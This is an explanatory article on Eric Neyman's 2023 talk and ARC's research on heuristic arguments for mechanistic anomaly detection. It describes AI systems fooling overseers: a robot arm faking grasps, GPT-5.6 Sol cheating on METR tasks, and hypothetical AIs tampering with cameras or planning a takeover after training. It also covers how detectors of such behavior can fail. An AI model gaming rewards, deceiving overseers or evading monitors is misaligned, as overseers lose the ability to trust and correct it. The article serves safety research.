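# Eric Neyman's 2023 talk on heuristic arguments for detecting anomalous model behavior

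## The talk and its argument

Heuristic arguments are a proposed kind of formal explanation for a neural network's behavior, weaker than a mathematical proof and open to revision. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk of a few minutes at a workshop in New Orleans, Eric Neyman (2023) described how such explanations might help with the AI safety problem of telling whether a model has done its task or fooled the people checking it. He proposed explaining why a model does well on cases its developers trust, then raising an alarm when it does well on a new case but the explanation doesn't account for that success.

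Neyman spoke as a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. According to his website, he did doctoral work in theoretical computer science at Columbia University under Tim Roughgarden, with a thesis on reasoning about uncertainty under limits on information, communication and computation. He first came to ARC as an intern in 2022. In September 2026, the staff list on ARC's website no longer included him.

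According to ARC, its theory team in June 2023 had three permanent members, Paul Christiano (the lead), Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, and up to three temporary researchers, who worked with them on problems close to pure mathematics. A separate evaluations team, ARC Evals, was leaving to become the independent non-profit METR. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu that July about the theory team's main project, mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an input on which a model's behavior has a different cause than it does on trusted data. The project lacked a definition of "cause", which heuristic arguments were meant to supply.

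ARC's research method explains why the talk contains no experiment. ARC drops an algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, so they can reject most ideas without running experiments. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss approaches that work because real models have some helpful structure.

Neyman spoke on 10 or 11 December 2023, at a workshop that the AI safety organization FAR AI hosted just before the machine learning conference NeurIPS. FAR AI dates the talk 9 December, but that cannot be right, because the workshop ran on the 10th and 11th. FAR AI's *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* gives the same wrong date for every session except Yoshua Bengio's keynote. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 149 participants, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. Neyman's was probably a lightning talk, since its transcript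 is under a thousand words. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had recommended $166,500 for the event. *Alignment workshop talks* lists an earlier talk on the same topic, mechanistic anomaly detection, by Christiano at the first workshop in the series, in February 2023.

### From a robot arm to a model's internals

Developers train many AI systems by reward. The system's results are scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Neyman began with the reward misspecification problem, in which an AI is rewarded for what looks good to the overseer when that differs from what the overseer wants.

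His example was a robot arm from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project on which Christiano also worked. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip closer to the goal. An algorithm inferred a reward function from those choices and trained the robot on it. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, which fooled the evaluators. Looking like a grasp from the camera's position was enough to win comparisons, so the behavior can be explained without assuming that the arm had a plan.

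OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Neyman imagined adding a second camera at another angle, since the arm cannot block both views at once. Both fixes improve the oversight process, meaning the people, sensors or assistant AIs used to judge a model's behavior and assign reward. For a real system, the equivalent might be a better protocol for checking its work, or other AIs that help check it.

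Many people in the field expect better oversight to be enough to align even artificial general intelligence. Neyman said he was fairly sympathetic to that view but thought it far from guaranteed, because a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit loopholes in the oversight deliberately. The arm found one blind spot by trial and error, and a second camera removes that blind spot. But a second camera would not stop a system capable enough to work out what both cameras can see and tamper with the feed.

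A case from 2026 supports half of this premise. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same agent setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* put the model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported that METR was still somewhat reassured, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behavior and the behavior was fairly overt.

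Neyman's argument depends on the harder case, in which an overseer can see no trace of the cheating. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, thinks training pushes models toward this. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that penalties for bad behavior could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and that recent years had made this failure look more likely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he claims that penalized models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Some evidence supports this forecast, but not enough to demonstrate that overseers will lose the ability to detect cheating.

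More observations of the kind an overseer already has will not help distinguish a completed task from a successful deception. Neyman noted that this holds almost by assumption, because a deception that those observations exposed would not have been successful. He turned instead to the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Working out how to close a gripper on a ball takes different computations from working out how to make a camera show a closed gripper, so the activations should differ systematically between the two, even where the footage does not.

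Neyman offered this as an intuition. In December 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had stated a closely related conjecture, that one can efficiently find a discriminator between actions that keep people safe and actions that tamper with the sensors. ARC had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample. If the conjecture is false, better oversight alone would not solve the problem, because even perfect labels for every situation would not be enough to train a detector.

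### Why an ordinary outlier test is not enough

Neyman then stated the problem in terms of an AI model M, a dataset D of inputs on which M, by assumption, does exactly what its developers want, and a new input x* on which M gets high reward. The question is whether M gets high reward on x* for anomalous reasons, meaning a different set of reasons from those behind its high reward on D.

To give an illustration that is not in the talk, D might consist of thousands of the robot's grasps that technicians verified by hand, and x* might be a new, unverified attempt that looks fine on both cameras. The assumption about D is important because if a few undetected deceptions slip into it, deception becomes one of the normal reasons for high reward, and a detector built on D will not flag it. The question also concerns new causes rather than bad ones, so a novel but honest way of picking up the ball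 would count as anomalous too.

Neyman had two objections to the obvious approach, plain outlier detection on the activations. This method records M's activations across D and on x*, then checks whether those on x* look unusual. Researchers have built similar detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose used models' internal features to flag test inputs that differ substantially from the training environment.

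One problem with detecting anomalies from a model's activations is that, at least when done naively, it treats all directions in activation space as equally important. A direction is any weighted combination of activations, and some combinations affect the model's behavior far more than others. A common outlier score measures how many standard deviations the new activations lie from the average, and three standard deviations count the same whether the combination tracks the position of a robot's gripper or the color of the wall behind it. Such a detector may flag a change in wall color but miss a small shift in the one combination that decides the outcome.

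The other objection is that anomalousness might not be a linear function of the activations. This is easiest to see with numbers. The following case is an illustration, built around a feature that Neyman mentioned only in passing, the product of three activations. Let each of three activations take the value +1 or −1, and let D contain these four patterns equally often:

| Input | First activation | Second activation | Third activation | Product |
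|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| x* | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

On D, each activation is +1 or −1 equally often, so its mean is 0. Each pair of activations agrees half the time, so the two are uncorrelated. A detector that uses only means and covariances therefore treats the three activations as unrelated, each with variance 1, and the standard squared distance from the average is the sum of their squares. That sum is 3 for x* and for every pattern in D, so the detector cannot distinguish x* from the patterns in D.

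Reweighting the activations does not fix a test based on their sum. Any weighted sum of the three activations averages to zero over both the four patterns in D and the four patterns whose product is −1, so no cutoff can separate the two groups. A test on the product detects x* because the product is +1 for every pattern in D and −1 for x*.

With three activations, one could also memorize the four patterns in D and flag everything else, but that does not scale. A layer of 1,000 activations contains more than 166 million different triples, not counting groups of four or five, and in any finite dataset some of their products will look regular by chance. Checking every product would raise so many false alarms that the real one would be hard to pick out, so a detector needs some reason to watch this product and ignore the rest.

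### Explain, predict, compare

Neyman took that reason from an explanation of the model's success. The hope is to find the features of M's activations that causally explain why M performs so well on D, and run outlier detection only on those.

The first step is to search for a heuristic argument that explains M's high performance on D. The explanation must be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived from M's weights and input distribution rather than from a record of its outputs, and it will involve certain features of the activations. The overseer then uses those features to predict M's reward on x*. If they account for the high reward there, M is doing well for the same reasons as on D, and the overseer does not flag x*. Otherwise, M must be doing well for some other reason, and the overseer flags x* as anomalous.

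In the same illustration, suppose the explanation of M's success on D is that later layers turn a product of +1 into a good grasp, which earns a reward of 1, and a product of −1 into a miss, which earns 0. On x* the product is −1, so the explanation predicts a reward of 0, but M receives 1. Something outside the explanation produced that reward, and the gap between the predicted and actual rewards flags x* as anomalous.

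The overseer predicts the reward on x* from the usual features alone to estimate what the reward would have been if only the usual reasons were at work. Running M on x* would just return the high reward that made x* worth investigating. The explanation must therefore leave out part of M. An explanation that reproduced all of M would predict the high reward even when it came from tampering, so it would never flag anything.

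The proposal needs only an explanation that a computer can check inputs against, not one that humans can understand. ARC regarded finding a human-comprehensible explanation as a significantly higher bar than finding any explanation at all. The core idea predates the talk, since ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described in November 2022 the problem of determining whether a diamond appears on a security camera for the normal reason, which is that it is still in the vault.

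No published response to the talk itself was found. Tan's recap of the workshop describes about ten presentations, including three on oversight and interpretability, but not Neyman's. The limited debate so far has been about ARC's posts and papers.

Neyman closed by saying that many challenges lay ahead, and offered to discuss them after the session. ARC's December 2022 post had already divided them into three tasks. The first is to define formally what counts as an explanation. The second, the detection step, is to check whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of a given explanation. The third is to find explanations of real models' behavior that are specific enough to distinguish a face in front of the camera from a camera rigged to show one. ARC thought the first two should be possible and expected significant progress on them within six months. It had no simple story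 about why the third should be tractable, and named this as the main technical risk. The talk, a year later, covers the third task with the words "First we search", which are half a sentence.

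## What a heuristic argument is

Neyman's overseer needs an explanation that a computer can use to make predictions. A mathematical proof is one kind of formal explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large neural network behaves well. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubted that researchers have any reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models.

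They also think that many true statements have no proof, even when there is a good reason to believe them. For example, a complicated rule might assign 0 or 1 to every whole number with no pattern and no bias. Beyond the first hundred numbers, the share of 1s will almost certainly never fall as low as 1%, because about half the outputs should be 1s. But a proof would have to exploit structure that the rule lacks. A network's good behavior may likewise have a reason but no proof. ARC wants heuristic arguments to state such reasons formally enough for a computer to process.

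### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Christiano and colleagues borrowed their main example from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. The example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The prime number theorem gives a way to estimate how many twin primes, or pairs of primes x and x + 2, there are with x up to N. It implies that a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same goes for x + 2. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, so the presumption of independence serves as a default. It means multiplying the two probabilities until someone points out a relation between the events. That gives a probability of roughly 1/ln²N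 for each x, and roughly N/ln²N pairs in total. This total grows without limit as N grows, so the estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The same step gives a badly wrong estimate for x and x + 1. The calculation doesn't change, so it again predicts about N/ln²N prime pairs and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

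That probability accounts only for chance errors. For example, the method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, which is an ordinary error of this kind. The probability doesn't account for the possibility that someone will notice a correlation the calculation left out.

Noticing correlations also changes the twin prime estimate, though far less. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Divisibility by larger primes lowers the estimate by smaller amounts. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate from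 N/ln²N to roughly 1.32 N/ln²N.

The method has a good but imperfect record in number theory. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and a counterexample appeared in 1988. But the same reasoning predicts solutions to a³ + b³ = c³, which has none. There, an algebraic identity turns any solution into further solutions, so the argument is wrong to presume that different solutions are unrelated. Christiano and colleagues guessed they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal standard they could not rule out their own bias.

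### From proof verifier to heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true" or "false" if the proof is valid and no verdict otherwise. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns a best guess of the quantity. It takes a set because no single argument is conclusive, and one may be a reason to raise the estimate while another is a reason to lower it. The estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it is given.

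*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit is expected to average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Each argument calculates one digit. The first finds that the digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second finds that the digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

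The 2022 paper listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some version of that proof works as an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it (respect for proofs).
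- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The conditions on irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think" precisely. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

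They deliberately did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the task is to estimate their sum. With no information, the estimate is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2.

### A circuit worked by hand

Christiano and colleagues proposed, as a test case, estimating how often a logic circuit outputs 1 on random input bits. A small circuit, chosen here for illustration, computes "(a and b) or (a and c)", where a, b and c are fair coin flips worth 0 or 1.

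If we presume that the inputs to every gate are independent, each "and" is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The "or" is 0 only when both clauses are 0, so the estimate is 1 − (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16. The exact answer is 3/8, or 6/16, because the output is 1 only when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, which is true for three of the eight possible inputs.

The gap of 1/16 comes from the shared input a. Both clauses are 1 whenever a, b and c are all 1, which has probability 1/8, twice the 1/16 it would be if the clauses were independent. Because of this extra overlap, fewer inputs make at least one clause true.

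A heuristic argument that accounts for the shared input corrects the estimate. When a is 0, the output is 0. When a is 1, the circuit reduces to "b or c", which is 1 with probability 3/4. Since a is 1 half the time, the output is 1 with probability 3/8.

### Why sampling does not count as an explanation

Running the circuit on a thousand random inputs would also give a figure near 3/8. Christiano and colleagues concede that sampling can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it cannot overlook a key consideration. But sampling doesn't show why the answer is 3/8, since it would give the same result for any circuit that computes the same function, however different its design.

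ARC therefore wants estimators that work deductively, from the circuit's definition forward to its output. Neyman set the same condition in his talk when he asked for a mechanistic explanation. Sampling is inductive, since it involves observing outputs and inferring that something in the circuit must be producing them. ARC could not define the distinction formally. Banning randomness would not be enough, because running the circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs would explain just as little.

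A valid proof can also be a poor explanation. Checking every input is a valid proof, but for a circuit with n inputs it takes 2ⁿ steps, and each one seems to work out by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability that the estimator assigns to the fact given the explanation, minus the explanation's length. They thought a formula like this was right, but not this exact one, because some steps are more surprising than others.

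Two working methods for explaining networks already exist, causal scrubbing and compact proofs. Causal scrubbing, developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which internal computations matter. It replaces some of a model's activations with activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. This works on real models, but it is inductive in ARC's sense because it relies on sampled outputs. Compact proofs are deductive and certain. In 2024 work cited by Christiano and colleagues, Gross and others used computer-assisted proofs to guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers on algorithmic tasks. A short proof of a strong guarantee about a large network may not exist, and if one does, it may be too hard to find. Heuristic arguments would be deductive like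 proofs but allow for uncertainty, though there is still no satisfactory general estimator to evaluate them.

### Carrying correlations through a network

In 2022, ARC's most concrete candidate for an estimator was cumulant propagation. It applies to a network of addition and multiplication gates whose inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A neural network's weighted sums fit this description directly, but its nonlinear steps need further approximations.

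The simplest version, mean propagation, goes through the gates in order and estimates the average value at each. It adds the means at an addition gate and multiplies them at a multiplication gate. This fails when a number is multiplied by itself. Each input z has mean 0, so mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

Covariance propagation also carries forward the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the estimated mean of z² is now 0 × 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. But the covariance of a product with a third value depends on how all three values interact, which covariance propagation doesn't track. It therefore assumes that the values are jointly normal, which means pairwise covariances capture every relation among them.

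Cumulant propagation removes this limit by tracking larger groups. The joint cumulant of a group of variables is the part of their average product that smaller groups do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three, writing E for the average, it is:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

The method sets every cumulant it does not track to zero, which extends the presumption of independence to groups of any size. A heuristic argument is then a list of the cumulants worth tracking.

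In the earlier example, only the product of all three activations revealed the anomaly. Their joint cumulant on the trusted data is 1. An argument that lists this triple provides a reason to track it in the estimate and leave out the other triples.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless found the method inadequate because it does not respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator tracks the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, which are both 0.9, but not that of X and Z, which it assumes is 0. It therefore estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though the average of a square cannot be negative.

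This case is easy to fix. If X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, a better default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. For higher-order cumulants, ARC knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing each negative estimate with 0 would discard the information used to produce it and could break linearity. ARC made finding a better algorithm its research priority for formalizing the presumption of independence, and later returned to cumulant propagation for random networks.

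### Cherry-picked arguments

A biased choice of arguments could skew the estimate even if the estimator has all six properties. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, fifty of them +1 and fifty −1, so the true value is 0. With no information about the signs, the estimator starts at 0. If someone reveals only the fifty positive terms, the estimate rises to 50, even though every argument is a correct calculation. Proofs don't have this weakness, since a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter who selected it.

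Letting two opponents choose the arguments doesn't solve the problem. Take 90 terms, thirty worth +2 and sixty worth −1, which again add up to 0. If each argument reveals one term, the side that wants a high estimate raises it by 2 each turn, and the other side lowers it by only 1. After thirty turns each, the estimate is 30. It returns to 0 only once the low side reveals all its remaining terms. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite version in which the estimate rises forever although the true sum is finite. They also show that proving upper and lower bounds on a quantity does not guarantee that its estimate will converge.

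To correct for this, an estimator would have to reason about how the arguments were selected, but its definition gives it no information about that. The authors thought the problem affected only badly behaved quantities, but admitted that a subtler version affecting arbitrary quantities would "call into question the entire project".

This matters for Neyman's proposal because its first step is to search for an argument that explains high performance. A search that favors arguments that produce a high estimate is a form of cherry-picking. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues suggested penalizing an argument for each computation it contains, which would steer the search toward short explanations. The estimator would still give a misleading estimate if it were given a cherry-picked argument.

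### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

The original properties were also too permissive. In his doctoral thesis, Neyman described an algorithm for logic circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but whose estimates still shift in response to uninformative arguments. The 2024 paper is an attempt to find a further property that would exclude such algorithms. It starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, just as a person who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

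Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Their first formal version of the principle, iterated estimation, applies when Π′ is a subset of Π:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square root example, an estimator given only the digit for √101 estimates the sum at 90.5. Its prediction of its estimate after receiving the digit for √102 should also be 90.5.

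Error orthogonality is a stronger demand. For any other quantity X, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π, it requires:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

An estimate of X based on the arguments already available should not help predict the error in the estimate of Y. If it did, adding some multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would make the Y estimate more accurate.

Both properties are awkward to use because they require the estimator to estimate its own output. A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognizes such questions and returns the current estimate, without making the estimator better at anything else. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the estimator's own code, so it is of little help in writing that code.

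The researchers therefore tried replacing self-prediction with accuracy over a known distribution of problems. Under this standard, the estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with chosen predictors, such as the estimates from individual arguments. Linear regression can in principle combine several estimates to meet these conditions, but the researchers found difficulties on two test problems.

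One problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated normal variables. Finding the regression weights for just two predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which no fast algorithm is known. The paper conjectures that no efficient method of any kind can combine such estimates exactly. It gives an efficient approximate method, but this slows down badly when the predictors are nearly redundant.

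The other problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is calculated by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. Regression combined three simple estimates accurately, but it could give a negative estimate for a matrix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A more natural formula avoided negative estimates for such matrices but was not accurate in the required sense.

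The choice of distribution was also arbitrary, and the authors wanted an estimator that did not depend on one. They gave up on accuracy as a substitute and had no replacement they were happy with.

### Does every regularity have a reason?

Even a perfect estimator would be little use if no short argument could explain why some networks behave well. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to recognize a heuristic argument for this. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities in mathematics now have such an explanation, even those without a proof. Their best candidate for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as the standard axioms of set theory.

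Another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, expressed a similar belief in 2023 as the no-coincidence principle: when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from their output.

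A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If their outputs behaved like random strings, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should. The chance that none does is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a circuit with property P looks like an outrageous coincidence.

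The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice string makes the program accept, but for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that running time and advice length grow at most polynomially with the circuit's size. The advice serves as the explanation. It need not be a proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the program had to reject all of those circuits, the advice would be a short proof, and most theorists doubt that short proofs always exist for claims that no input does a certain thing.

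ARC presented this as a conjecture. One objection is that property P might not be rare among random circuits, in which case a circuit having it would be no coincidence. Hilton replied that ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture. He thought this very unlikely, because P's rarity follows from a widely studied assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random shufflings of their inputs.

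Another objection, which Hilton agreed with, is that some coincidences have no explanation. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten will be true by chance. The principle applies only when coincidences occur much more often than this calculation predicts.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* addresses the 99% threshold, which may also look arbitrary. It offers a proof that, under an extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

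A proof of the conjecture would still leave a large gap between reversible circuits and trained networks. It would also show only that each circuit with property P has a short advice string, not how to find it.

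## Detecting behavior that has a new cause

Even if the search finds a formal explanation of why a model does well on trusted data, the overseer must still decide whether that explanation covers a new input. ARC worked on this step as a way to solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer's observations could be fake.

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and the owners use its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. Under some plans the cameras will show a diamond because it is still there, and under others because someone has tampered with them or left a fake.

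In ARC's November 2022 post, Christiano proposed checking whether the normal reason for the picture still applies on each new input. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image doesn't change, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, no longer holds. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its arrangement because small disturbances don't alter it, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance engineered to end in the same arrangement.

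### Scoring an input by the least favorable explanation

A complete explanation of the behavior on D will probably include some bad causes. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in D, tampering had some small probability there, so it belongs in the explanation as a minor cause. The overseer doesn't know which parts of the explanation are the bad ones. Christiano's procedure requires only a limit on how much they contribute:

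1. Find an explanation for the behavior on D, in this case that the diamond usually appears safe.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behavior on D due to bad causes.
3. List the sub-explanations, which include some of the causes and ignore the others. Keep every one that still explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D.
4. For a new input x\*, calculate how much of the behavior each remaining sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the score, and a low score flags x\*.

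Bad causes contribute less than ε, so the sub-explanation made up of all the good causes always survives step 3. The overseer can't identify it among the survivors, so it requires every survivor to explain x\*. If they all do, the good causes explain it too.

Suppose the diamond appears safe on D for one of three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.70), a lock stops the thief (0.2999), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.0001). With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation must cover at least 0.999 of the behavior.

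| Causes included | Share explained on D | Kept? | Explains an input driven by the lock? | Explains an input driven by tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, lock, tampering | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No theft, lock | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No theft, tampering | 0.7001 | No | – | – |
| Lock, tampering | 0.3 | No | – | – |

No sub-explanation with only one cause covers enough to survive. Both surviving sub-explanations include the lock, so an input driven by the lock scores 1 and passes. One of them omits tampering, so an input driven by tampering scores 0 and the method flags it, without the overseer having to know that tampering is the bad cause.

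The same ε fails if the behavior has 1,000 equally likely causes. Each cause accounts for 0.001 of the behavior, so an explanation that omits any one of them still covers 0.999. Whichever cause produces the behavior on x\*, some sub-explanation that still covers enough of the behavior omits it, so the method flags every input. Christiano gave a version of this problem with a billion kinds of object permanence, each as rare as ε.

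Lowering ε to 0.0005 would fix the example with 1,000 causes, but only if bad causes make up less than 0.0005 of the behavior on D. In general, ε has to be larger than the combined share of all the bad causes and smaller than the share of any good cause the overseer wants to let through. A model that relies on many rare tricks therefore needs a very clean dataset. Christiano's other remedy was to ask the AI for plans that succeed for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

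He also had to restrict what counts as a sub-explanation. A sub-explanation should pick out causes, as one picks terms from a sum, without sorting individual cases into good and bad. Otherwise "everything except x\*" would count as a sub-explanation. It would cover all of D and none of x\*, so the method would again flag every input. ARC had no general definition of an explanation whose parts can be removed this way.

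### How finely to describe a cause

The causes in the vault example are already labeled, but in a real model somebody has to decide when two pieces of reasoning count as the same cause. In his 2023 interview with Xu, Filan described an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training ends on day 40, D contains only good behavior, and when the AI takes over on day 50 it is following the same plan it followed during training.

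Xu replied that an explanation of the good behavior on D would have to include the claim that the date check, "is it before day 50?", always returns true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer holds and the method raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI will do next. But Xu conceded that the same rule would flag harmless changes, such as when a model trained only on dates before 2024 runs on New Year's Day 2024.

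Neyman thought this was manageable when new inputs come from the same distribution as D. With a million clean cases, any mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million would probably have appeared already. An overseer can then flag any new mechanism and expect a false alarm rate of around one in a million. More data lowers the rate.

The guarantee no longer holds when the world changes. Xu hoped that a model would count as doing the same thing if it learned to add small numbers and then added larger ones with the same algorithm. He hoped the same for an AI journalist that reports an unprecedented coup using its usual methods. Filan countered with the example of an AI in the Russian military command that has to respond to the coup. Its reasoning is the same as before only at a very high level. At that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also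 doing the same thing when it takes over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year and became skeptical of its agenda, made a similar argument in his 2025 series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An AI that seeks power may behave well in training because that is useful at the time, and later betray people for the same reason. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case D is not clean and the betrayal is not new. Matolcsi saw no reason why there should be a description of causes fine enough to catch the betrayal but coarse enough to ignore harmless novelty. Xu's answer works for the date check, but neither Xu nor ARC has shown that such a description exists in general.

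ARC often avoided the problem by studying an easier case. It assumed a slow model that people trust and a fast model trained to give the same answers, and defined an anomaly as a disagreement between them. The detector then has to predict disagreements without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubted that this helps. A strong chess program and a search of every line of play often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the program's activations to steps of the search.

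### Good surprises and two sensors

Christiano recognized in 2022 that the method might also flag harmless behavior. Suppose D contains no robbery attempts, and then a thief breaks in and the AI stops him with a clever new defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that played no part in keeping it safe on D, so the method may flag the defense as readily as tampering.

Neyman had two partial answers. First, an AI confined to familiar causes could still find plans that no human would think of. Second, if the worry is that an AI will turn on its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine. Neither answer helps an owner who needs the new defense to work right away.

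His more ambitious answer adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense keeps the diamond in place, and its presence makes both the camera and the plate look normal. Tampering has to make both look normal without the diamond there. The revised procedure searches only sub-explanations that account for each sensor's reading on x\* separately and for nearly all of the sensors' agreement on D. Among these, it looks for the one that accounts for the least of their agreement on x\*.

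With the new defense, a sub-explanation can account for the readings only if it includes the step from the defense to the diamond being safe. It already includes the step from the diamond being safe to the two sensors agreeing, because that step is needed to explain the agreement on D. It therefore also explains the agreement on x\*, and the method does not flag the defense. With tampering, a sub-explanation can include the effects on the camera and the plate but leave out the fact that one tamperer caused both. The agreement is then unexplained, so the method flags the input.

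Christiano thought this plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but mostly set it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations work. Matolcsi describes a later variant that looks for tampering by deleting half of the AI's actions. If the AI was honest, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same empty vault. If the AI was tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another doesn't.

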